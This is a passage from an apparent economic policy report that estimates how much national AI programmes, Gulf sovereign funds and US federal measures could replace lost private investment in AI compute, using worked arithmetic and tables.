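South Korea has gone furthest in trying to produce a national model. In August 2025 it chose five teams, gave them chips, data and money for staff, and planned to eliminate the weakest every six months until two remained. The teams had to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, a target that rises each time an American or Chinese developer releases a better model. In January 2026 officials removed two teams. One of them, the internet company Naver, was removed partly because it had reused a component from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and the judges wanted models that Koreans had trained from scratch.

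Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government would support a new company, with SoftBank among its backers, with ¥1 trillion over five years. The company would build a large domestic AI model, which the government hoped could also be used in robots. India gave Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, free use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months, and Sarvam released two models designed around Indian languages in February 2026.

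Bego finds that governments now have national security as well as economic reasons for national compute programmes. Japan's efforts are part of a wider policy of relying less on foreign suppliers for anything essential. India's efforts followed a short conflict with Pakistan in 2025, in which many observers thought Indian high-tech weapons had underperformed.

Of the national programmes, only the EU's and South Korea's come close to aiming at the frontier, and neither has the money for it. The EU's entire gigafactory plan, including private funding, amounts to a little over a third of the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in one share sale. Sarvam and most of the others aim more modestly for a good enough model that their government can control and that handles local languages well.

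### The sovereignty premium

A home-grown system usually costs more than the best foreign one or does less for the same price, and the difference is known as the sovereignty premium. Much of it comes from scale. Suppose a chip costs its owner $1.80 an hour, counting the purchase price, the building and the electricity, whether or not anyone uses it. An American cloud company that sells 90 percent of the hours can break even at

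$1.80 ÷ 0.90 = $2.00 an hour.

A national data centre with fewer customers might sell 60 percent, and then it needs

$1.80 ÷ 0.60 = $3.00 an hour.

In this invented example, customers or taxpayers have to cover a 50 percent premium. A government that refuses foreign components, as South Korea did with Naver's, adds to the premium because its developers must repeat work that others have already published. The premium also inflates any replacement share, since at 50 percent a public dollar buys only two-thirds of the compute that a private dollar would have bought.

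Governments fund domestic compute because they fear losing access to foreign technology. In February 2025, according to Bego, the Trump administration threatened to cut Ukraine off from SpaceX's Starlink satellite service during negotiations over minerals. Later that year, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after American sanctions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, and the American CLOUD Act can oblige them to hand over data they store abroad. In a March 2026 poll that Bego cites, 86 percent of Europeans thought it plausible that the United States would suddenly restrict their access to critical technology.

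An American company could not switch off a European-owned data centre or be ordered to hand over its data. But as Stan points out, the gigafactories would still use American chips. The US government could refuse to sell the next generation, though the installed machines would keep running. Bego thinks full self-sufficiency is out of reach for every country except possibly China, so the premium buys protection against only some kinds of pressure.

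### Gulf money in American developers

Abu Dhabi launched the investment company MGX in partnership with Mubadala, one of its sovereign wealth funds, and G42, its main AI company. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, lists MGX's stakes in three competing frontier developers. MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic, joined a later $65 billion round and bought more shares when the company went public. It also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round and joined xAI's $20 billion round.

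These are the same investments that private funds make, but "co-led" can overstate a fund's contribution. In February 2026 Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* reported that MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars in a round of more than $20 billion, which would be under 5 percent. The round later grew to $30 billion, and MGX's final contribution may have grown with it. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. AI companies had raised $416.6 billion by the middle of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*. MGX's maximum planned investment for a full year would have covered 2.4 percent of that total, which was raised in about six months.

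MGX's holdings also rise and fall with the market. MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the close on 19 November, when they stood at $97.17. The next day they closed at $88.91, down 8.5 percent. The stake must have been worth more than the gain on it, so MGX lost at least $1.7 billion on paper that day. A state fund that does not need to sell can wait for a recovery, which is an advantage over a private fund whose investors want their money back. It is less clear whether MGX's owners would add money while its existing holdings were falling.

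### Data centres in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and develop models. By September 2026 the PIF wanted its companies to draw less on the state, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Humain was preparing to list its shares, possibly by 2029, and looking for outside investors to put $2.5 billion into new data centres.

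*Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reported on 2 November that Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, had completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain. Aramco is paying the $2.6 billion during 2026 and also contributing computing assets. A week later, a Saudi infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026). About $293 million of the loan is for chips that would draw 25 megawatts, and about $373 million is for power lines and substations that could serve a full gigawatt, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

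Humain's plans grew over the same weeks. In September it was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, and by November the figure was 3 gigawatts, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. At Nebius's price, 3 gigawatts would cost $150 billion, and the autumn's cash and loans together cover

$3.3 billion ÷ $150 billion ≈ 0.02, or 2 percent.

Humain also rents much of its capacity to foreign customers. In October it added 84 megawatts to its deal with Nvidia, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of them were for an unnamed American customer.

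The United Arab Emirates is building on a larger scale. G42 is leading a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion and involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete.

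The clearest changes since October have been expansions, and both countries' projects moved ahead while share prices fell. None of this looks like a response to the fall, since Aramco and the PIF had agreed on the outline of the Humain deal a year earlier, and the infrastructure loans implement part of a framework that the two sides signed in January.

### What Washington asks in return for chips

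Gulf data centres need American chips, and the American government decides who may buy them. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that, in exchange for access to chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Part of what the Emirates spend on their own sovereignty therefore finances American capacity.

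In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into a more trusted export category, A:5. Hancock reports this lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. To keep that access after that, G42 may have to change its ownership, and its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst Hancock quotes, thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

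If G42 did sell a majority stake, the Emirates' national AI champion would become foreign-owned in exchange for chips. The arrangement also draws the Gulf into the contest between Washington and Beijing. Under the terms Reuters describes, the Emirates had to choose a side but did not have to lower any safety standard.

### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site.

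Winston Ma, a former executive of China's sovereign wealth fund, argues that the region's data centres withstood the attacks well, because Iran hit only three of 233 and operators moved the work elsewhere. His count is fair, but Reuters found in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal. A multi-gigawatt campus would also be a far more attractive target than an ordinary data centre.

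Emirati officials have responded by revising the plans for the campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and underground facilities. Two people said the most sensitive facilities might go inside mountains, and that the first gigawatt would go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Spending on blast-resistant concrete and missile interceptors will probably mean that each dollar of the budget builds less computing capacity than planned.

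Gulf funds kept investing heavily during the war, although some observers had expected it to sharply reduce their investment abroad. DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) forecast in March that more of the money would stay at home, and a Gulf official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni of Reuters that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their commitments and might reverse some pledges. But Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf's*, found that the funds had made more deals in the first three months of the war. Zawya's *UAE's Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026* counted $53.9 billion of investment in the first half of the year. Belbagi (2026), in *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?*, calls that a record and adds that nearly half went to the United States. In October Martin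 (2026), in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, still expected one of the funds' busiest years.

A deal that closes in May may reflect a decision made the previous autumn, so a change of plans can take months to appear in these figures. They do rule out a sudden withdrawal. The tighter limits on Humain suggest that Saudi Arabia, at least, had less to spare than before.

### Annual spending against the shortfall

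The headline totals are enormous. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from a Washington think tank, puts the technology investments that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates had pledged to the United States at roughly $2.5 trillion. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that seven of the largest Gulf funds invested $119 billion in 2025, in all industries and all countries. At that rate the pledge would take

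$2.5 trillion ÷ $119 billion a year ≈ 21 years

even if the funds bought nothing else. Other state companies could contribute too, but a yearly figure is clearly the better guide.

The table converts the main programmes to dollars a year at approximate exchange rates. It assumes the EU's €10 billion is spread over five years, since the money has no fixed schedule. The South Korean figure is the government's whole AI budget for 2026, including training courses and robotics. The Humain figure combines Aramco's cash with the full amount of the infrastructure loans.

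| Programme | Money promised | Per year | Share of the $250 billion shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (public part) | $11.4 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.9 percent |
| South Korea (all AI spending) | $7 billion in 2026 | $7 billion | 2.8 percent |
| Japan (national model company) | $6.5 billion over five years | $1.3 billion | 0.5 percent |
| Britain (public computing) | $2.7 billion by 2030 | $0.5 billion | 0.2 percent |
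| Canada | $1.4 billion over five years | $0.3 billion | 0.1 percent |
| India | $1.2 billion over five years | $0.2 billion | 0.1 percent |
| MGX | up to $10 billion a year | $10 billion | 4 percent |
| Humain | $3.3 billion in 2026 | $3.3 billion | 1.3 percent |

The total is

$24.9 billion ÷ $250 billion ≈ 0.10.

If the Emirates also paid for the whole of Stargate UAE over three years, that would add $10 billion a year and bring the share to about 14 percent.

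Even 10 percent is too high for a replacement share, which counts only new money that buys compute. Governments had announced almost everything in the table before October. Much of MGX's spending buys stakes in companies, and that money reaches a data centre only if the company spends it on one. For example, MGX's purchase of the American operator Aligned Data Centers added nothing to the world's capacity, though the further $5 billion that MGX and its partners committed to expanding the business should add some.

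MGX's money is also already at work in the boom. When it invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic rents machines from Amazon or Microsoft, the rent helps to pay for capital spending that the $828 billion already includes. To replace lost private money, state funds would have to invest more than they did before. Ma cites an estimate that sovereign investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025. If they raised that by half and spent the whole increase on compute, they would fill

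$33 billion ÷ $250 billion ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percent of the gap. The Gulf funds could in theory do much more. At the pace of the first half of 2026 they invest about $108 billion a year in everything from airports to football, equal to 43 percent of the shortfall. No government is likely to put all of its savings into one industry just after that industry has lost its private backers.

### Dependence on private partners

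Many of these programmes depend on the same investors they would have to replace in a downturn. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion, or two-thirds, of the gigafactory money. If they cut that by 30 percent, to €14 billion, and the public part stayed at €10 billion, the programme would shrink to €24 billion. If the Commission instead kept its ratio of one public euro for every two private ones, the public part would fall to €7 billion and the total to €21 billion. Such a matching rule sensibly protects taxpayers in good times, but in a bust it reduces public funding just when that funding would have to grow for the state to replace private investment as forecast.

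MGX is also exposed to a market correction because it relies on outside investors. It raised its $49 billion fund from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale. Investors have already committed the money, so MGX could keep investing $10 billion a year for about five years. A second fund would have to attract investors after a crash, and Humain's planned share listing would face the same market.

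A correction could also help the EU. It has committed only a tenth of its planned public funding, so its slow procurement, normally a handicap, could let it buy equipment after prices fell. But governments would have to keep their funding promises through a slump that also cut their tax revenue, and Britain dropped such a promise in 2024 without a slump.

### Public tenders and sovereign wealth funds

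Spending on European programmes is fairly transparent. The Commission publishes its calls for bids and the award conditions, losing bidders can complain, and the EU's auditors can examine the spending. Researchers apply for time on EuroHPC machines under published rules. Any model that a company trains there and sells in Europe falls under the EU AI Act, although the Act exempts military uses. Companies that use a gigafactory could still keep their models secret, since a subsidy for the building does not give the public a right to the weights.

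Sovereign wealth funds choose what to disclose. The figures on MGX's Anthropic gain came from a spokesperson's comments to a news agency, and MGX's accounts of its board meetings list deals and praise their growth. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that complete data on Gulf investment abroad are hard to get, partly because some of the money goes through intermediaries. Anthropic's listing required Anthropic, but not MGX, to publish accounts. Kurt Davis Jr, a finance adviser whom Hancock quotes, expects a listing to bring audited disclosure to Humain, so taking on private shareholders would make this state company more open.

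In the Emirates, investment and national security are also closely linked. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the country's national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs MGX. His roles make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision by MGX is commercial or strategic. A stake in a foreign developer does not by itself give him access to its models, and American rules on foreign investment can limit what a foreign shareholder sees.

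MGX said that Anthropic's $65 billion round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", which Anthropic planned to do anyway. MGX has announced no safety condition on any of its investments. Private investors seldom impose one either, so replacing some of them with MGX would probably make little difference to safety.

MGX owns part of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it has no obvious reason to want one of them to cut corners to beat the others. But it gains when all three grow quickly, and its money helps them keep going. The European and Asian programmes give their governments little to race with, since none is near the frontier. Bego warns, however, that governments and companies that come to depend on each other could feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. South Korea's contest is the most likely place for that to begin, because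 its teams face elimination every six months and have to catch up with foreign models that keep improving.

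## The United States: company stakes, rescue proposals and the defence budget

The public programmes of Europe, Asia and the Gulf are too small to fill a $250 billion gap. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and could fill the gap if Congress chose to, but it had not begun to do so by early December 2026. Even on generous assumptions, federal spending on compute is 1 to 3 percent of the reference shortfall, and most of the defence budget's money for autonomous systems is for drones. Loan guarantees and tax credits could do far more than grants or contracts, but the largest would need a vote in Congress, where some members of the incoming majority are already campaigning against a rescue.

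### Loans and guarantees

A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay a company's lenders if the company cannot. Lenders then charge less interest because they are relying on the government's credit. A data-centre builder that borrowed $10 billion at 9 percent would pay $900 million of interest a year. If a guarantee lowered the rate to 5 percent, it would pay $500 million.

American budget law makes agencies estimate the expected loss in advance, and Congress has to provide only that amount. The estimate multiplies the sum guaranteed by the chance of default and by the share of the money that lenders would lose. If the government guaranteed the whole reference shortfall, with a 10 percent chance of default and half the money lost, the cost would be

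$250 billion × 0.10 × 0.5 = $12.5 billion.

In October, CoreWeave's bond prices implied a 60 percent chance of default. At that rate the cost would be

$250 billion × 0.60 × 0.5 = $75 billion.

Bond prices overstate the true chance of default, because investors also want to be paid for bearing the risk. Guarantees would still be cheap for Microsoft, which can borrow without them, and expensive for the neoclouds that need them. A guarantee does not count towards the replacement share, because the lenders' money would still be private, but it could keep far more private money flowing than a grant of the same cost.

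Two federal lenders already work this way. In July 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital $500 million to support up to $100 billion of loans, mainly for critical minerals and other supply chains. That sum is enough only if the expected loss is about half a cent per dollar, which no neocloud could credibly promise. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to expand the office's lending in 2027. The Energy Department has lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described that loan to the Senate banking committee as part of a bailout already under way. Her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026) also lists federal land for data centres and help selling American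 AI abroad.

### Government shares in companies

A company gets cash when a government buys its newly issued shares. If the government buys shares from an existing shareholder, the cash goes to that shareholder, and a company that gives shares to the state gets nothing.

The main precedent is the government's stake in Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government took 433.3 million new Intel shares, 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Congress had funded them under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, and did not vote again before officials converted them into a share purchase. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its factory business.

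The Intel deal shows that the Trump administration will take a large stake in a struggling technology company on its own initiative. But it could do so only because Congress had already approved the money, and AI developers have no unpaid grants of that size to convert into shares. The amount was also small by AI standards, at less than a tenth of the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026.

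On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution", he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case days earlier, and many of Trump's supporters were hostile to the AI companies. AI shares were still rising, so the aim was to share the industry's gains. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was proposing that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to an American sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

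Altman's plan would bring the companies no cash, but it would give the government more to lose if their share prices fell. If the state held 5 percent of a company worth $500 billion, its stake would be worth $25 billion. A 40 percent fall in the share price would then cost taxpayers $10 billion on paper, giving officials a new reason to prevent one. Some conservatives object to any such stake. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, published in the right-wing magazine The New American on 1 November, Kyrylenko (2026) argued that government stakes would concentrate still more power in Washington.

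### Tax relief and permits

Since 2025 American companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. On $10 billion of chips, at a tax rate of 21 percent, that saves $2.1 billion at once instead of $420 million a year for five years. The total saving is the same, but having the money sooner is worth about $260 million at 7 percent interest, or 2.6 percent of the price of the chips. The Climate and Community Institute, an advocacy group, says Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion of federal tax in 2025, though they will pay some of that later. The deduction helps least in a slump, because it shrinks when companies buy less and gives no immediate benefit to a company without profits.

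A tax credit is more generous, since it comes straight off the tax bill. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the 35 percent credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. If the five biggest spenders cut their $828 billion by 30 percent, about $580 billion would remain, and if all of it qualified the credit would cost

0.35 × $580 billion ≈ $203 billion a year.

That figure is an upper limit, because some of the spending is abroad or unrelated to AI. It is still by far the largest sum in any proposal for federal help. Much of it would reward companies for data centres they were going to build anyway, so the extra compute would be worth much less than the cost to the Treasury. The proposal would need an act of Congress.

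Permits cost the government almost nothing. In November 2026 the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make it easier to build energy projects and data centres, and sent it to the House. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) call the bill a covert bailout in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation. They take the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who distinguished open rescues, such as cash or guarantees, from hidden ones, such as looser rules or protection from competition. They concede that the bill does not charge taxpayers for a rescue. They group it with other favours, including a decision in the summer by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, to exempt some data-centre debt from key rules. On 12 November the White House also urged agencies to limit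 companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer have a better case about the debt rules than about the bill. Faster permits help builders that have money and are waiting for approval, as many were in 2026, but not builders that cannot borrow. The SEC's exemption makes it easier to package risky data-centre loans and sell them to more investors, which matters when lenders pull back. But those investors may know less about what they are buying.

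### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to join the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into a single platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science and have AI agents plan and run experiments. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December 2025 it announced $320 million of early investments, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part.

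An executive order cannot provide new funding, so the programme's size depends on how much money Congress gives the department. The first $320 million equals about 0.1 percent of the reference shortfall, and part of it pays for software, data and scientists.

The department's newest supercomputers rely on private money. Under a model it announced in October 2025, companies such as AMD, Nvidia and Oracle supply machines and capital, the laboratories house them, and the two sides share the computing time. The companies may be less willing to help pay for public science in a slump. Myers West thinks they also gain because the laboratories hold large stores of genomic data that companies could use commercially.

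### How the rescue debate developed

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal backstop could help companies borrow to buy chips. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the idea "corporate entitlement". Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other developers would take the place of any that failed.

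Later that month Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that the country could not risk going backwards. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, regards both Sacks's post and Friar's remark as "trial balloons" for a rescue. In an interview in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he said that the industry had since turned to asking for government contracts and infrastructure, using the war in Iran as an argument. His report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, published in May 2026, urges Congress to refuse a bailout.

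The Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution on 29 October 2026 asking the House to oppose emergency lending, capital injections, debt guarantees and other special assistance for insolvent AI companies, and for financial firms that fail because of their exposure to AI (Casar, 2026). Those companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and federal help would go to workers and pensioners. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' announcement, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), lists 11 other House Democrats as supporters, along with trade unions and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

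Five days later the Democrats won both chambers. Waters is now expected to chair the House committee that oversees banks and markets (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*). The resolution would not be binding, and Casar wants a vote on it early in the new Congress (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*).

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed on 19 November with a Wall Street Journal article titled "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail". In a summary of the article, Schiff (2026) wrote that AI showed great promise but put the whole economy at risk. He also planned a Senate resolution against AI bailouts. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) carried a report that he would be the first senator to introduce one, and that Democrats saw AI companies' finances as a theme that would win over voters. On 1 December, in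 *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail*, Schiff (2026) put the past year's investment in AI at $1 trillion and asked Congress and regulators to protect families from the cost.

The House resolution leaves a large gap because it covers only insolvent companies, and a company usually knows it is in trouble well before it is insolvent. A big Pentagon order, share purchase or cheap loan at that stage could look like ordinary business, and officials could truthfully deny they were rescuing anyone.

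### The case for a rescue

Few companies can train frontier models, and a country that lost several of them could not quickly replace them. Researchers would leave within months, and chips would age while creditors argued in court. A bankruptcy judge has to get a good price for the creditors but does not have to keep a research team together. If Chinese state funds kept paying Chinese developers, the United States could lose its lead because of a bad year on the stock market. American agencies also increasingly depend on these companies' models. On this view, some early public funding would cost less than rebuilding the industry later.

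The other argument is about financial stability. Myers West cites an estimate that a crash could wipe out more than $20 trillion of household wealth, about $3 trillion more than the 2008 crisis did. She also cites research suggesting that a $1 trillion fall in share values cuts consumer spending by about $35 billion. At that rate,

20 × $35 billion = $700 billion

of spending would disappear, more than 2 percent of American national income. The Revolving Door Project, which opposes bailouts, notes that the credit-rating agency Fitch named an AI correction and the Iran war as the main short-term risks to financial markets.

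The companies' contracts could also spread the damage between them. By Myers West's count, OpenAI has promised to spend $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. If OpenAI failed, all four would lose revenue, and CoreWeave might not survive. Ordinary savers share the risk, since the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a fund that lent money for Meta's Hyperion data centre. A government that acted before the first failure might not have to rescue the lenders later.

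### The case against a rescue

Scherer's main reply is that technology companies are not banks. When banks stop lending to one another, other businesses cannot pay their staff, which is why governments rescued banks in 2008. An AI developer holds no deposits and runs no payment system, and under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code it can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. For cases where that is too slow, Scherer points to a proposal by Joseph Stiglitz and other economists for "speed bankruptcy", in which shareholders lose everything overnight and bondholders become the new owners. He accepts that failing private lenders could threaten the wider system, but existing law allows regulators to wind down large financial firms in an orderly way.

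Critics also doubt the security argument. Sacks himself counted at least five American frontier developers in 2025, so if one failed, others could hire its staff and buy its chips. Much military AI, such as software that combines data from many sensors, does not need a frontier model. Scherer cites researchers at the US Army War College who warn that commanders rely too readily on the output of generative AI. He also doubts that language models will ever automate much office work. That doubt looks less justified at the end of 2026 than it did in May, but his argument about bankruptcy does not depend on it.

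A rescue would also reward the people who took the risks. Companies that expect a rescue will borrow more, as the rocket makers' soft budget constraint suggests, and private investors keep the gains if the bet succeeds. Much of the money would go to suppliers, so a government that kept OpenAI solvent would in practice be paying what OpenAI owes Oracle and Microsoft.

Financial stability is a better reason to help lenders and households than to help AI developers. Keeping a developer open does little to restore the share prices that household wealth depends on, and extra unemployment pay would support spending more directly. The security argument is stronger, because a merger of the last few developers would leave the government dependent on one or two companies. But at most it justifies keeping a few research teams and their computers together, which would cost far less than $250 billion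 a year and would not save the neoclouds.

### Drones in the defence budget

In April 2026, months before share prices peaked, the Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in the 2027 financial year. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $1.15 trillion would come from the yearly spending bills. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority.

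The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees drones and other unmanned systems, drew the most attention. Defense One (2026) put it at $54.6 billion, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. The group took over from Replicator, a programme started in 2023 to build large numbers of cheap drones as a counter to China. According to Task & Purpose, a Pentagon official gave the figure as $53.6 billion and said it covered buying, operating and maintaining all unmanned systems, and training people to use them. Part of the increase therefore comes from putting existing work under a new heading.

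Little of this money would reach a frontier developer. A drone finds its way and recognises targets with small models that run on its own chips, and most of its cost is in airframes, motors, sensors and explosives. The Pentagon's 2026 request is a useful guide because it listed autonomy separately. Of the $13.4 billion in that request, about $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft and about $1.2 billion, or 9 percent, was for software and other work that links systems together. Applying the same share to the 2027 request gives

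0.09 × $53.6 billion ≈ $4.8 billion.

Most of the increase also relied on reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense, and by the end of October that plan was failing. Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*, reported that Republicans were divided and that officials were preparing for about $1.1 trillion instead. The Senate's version of the yearly bill comes to about $1.07 trillion. It includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Of that, an extra $3 billion is for the autonomous warfare group, less than 6 percent of what the administration wanted for it.

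The senators objected to paying for lasting needs with one-off money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. A government that used such money to fill a sudden gap in AI funding would probably be late.

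The Senate bill also includes $203 billion for research, development and testing, nearly as much as the reference shortfall. Most of it goes to aircraft, missiles, ships and satellites. AI projects are spread across these programmes, so the total is a poor measure of the Pentagon's AI spending. As in 2002 and 2003, weapons account for most of the growth in the request. The stated reasons for the request are the war with Iran and rivalry with China.

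### Contracts with frontier developers

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, the most it can spend without a new agreement. The amount that matters for a company's finances is what the government has legally committed. When OpenAI signed, that was just under $2 million, or 1 percent of the maximum. The Pentagon may have committed more since. It later fell out with Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's models.

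Even if the Pentagon spent all four ceilings in a single year,

4 × $200 million = $800 million,

which is about 0.3 percent of the reference shortfall and less than 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. At those prices the companies were subsidising the government in the hope of later sales. Federal business could grow quickly from such a small base, but would have to grow several-hundredfold to replace lost investment. Unlike Iridium's new owners, who took over finished satellites, a frontier developer also has to keep paying for new chips and new models.

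### How the Iran war squeezed spending on AI software

War can take money away from new technology, even though it usually brings an army more money overall. In June 2026 Trump signed two directives ordering the government, and the armed forces in particular, to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, explains why commanders had little to spend on AI. The Pentagon buys most of its command software from its operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for fuel, repairs and training. The war that began in February drained those accounts. By May the Pentagon put the war's cost at $29 billion, and the think tank CSIS later estimated it at $34 billion to $42 billion. The head of the navy said he was already cutting exercises, flying hours and recruit training.

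The White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defence. The defence portion included $21 billion for munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs, but nothing specifically for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail.

Lackey discloses that his company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military, so he has an interest in a separate budget line. His description of the strain on existing accounts is still plausible, since the navy's chief also described the cuts. Commanders may not buy less software without a dedicated line, because the $17.3 billion would relieve the accounts that pay for it. But in the short run the war seems to have made it harder for the Pentagon to buy AI, while giving companies a better argument for selling it. Lackey also points out that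 new defence-technology companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending, despite heavy private investment in them.

### The federal share of the shortfall

The table adds up the identifiable federal money that could pay for compute or the electricity to run it, on the generous assumption that the government spends it all within one year. The third row is AI funding that Myers West found in the tax and spending law of July 2025, and it may overlap with the Genesis Mission's awards.

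| Federal money | Amount | Share of the $250 billion shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Four frontier contracts, at their ceilings | $0.8 billion | 0.3 percent |
| First Genesis Mission investments | $0.3 billion | 0.1 percent |
| AI funding in the 2025 tax and spending law | $1.0 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Three Mile Island loan | $1.0 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Software share (9 percent) of the Senate's extra drone money | $0.3 billion | 0.1 percent |
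| Total | $3.4 billion | 1.4 percent |

If Congress had granted the full drone request, the software share would have been $4.8 billion and the total about 3 percent. The Intel stake is not in the table because it paid for chip factories with money Congress had already approved. All these sums date from before the fall in share prices, so the replacement share in the strict sense was still about zero in early December.

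### What Congress can block and what the president can do alone

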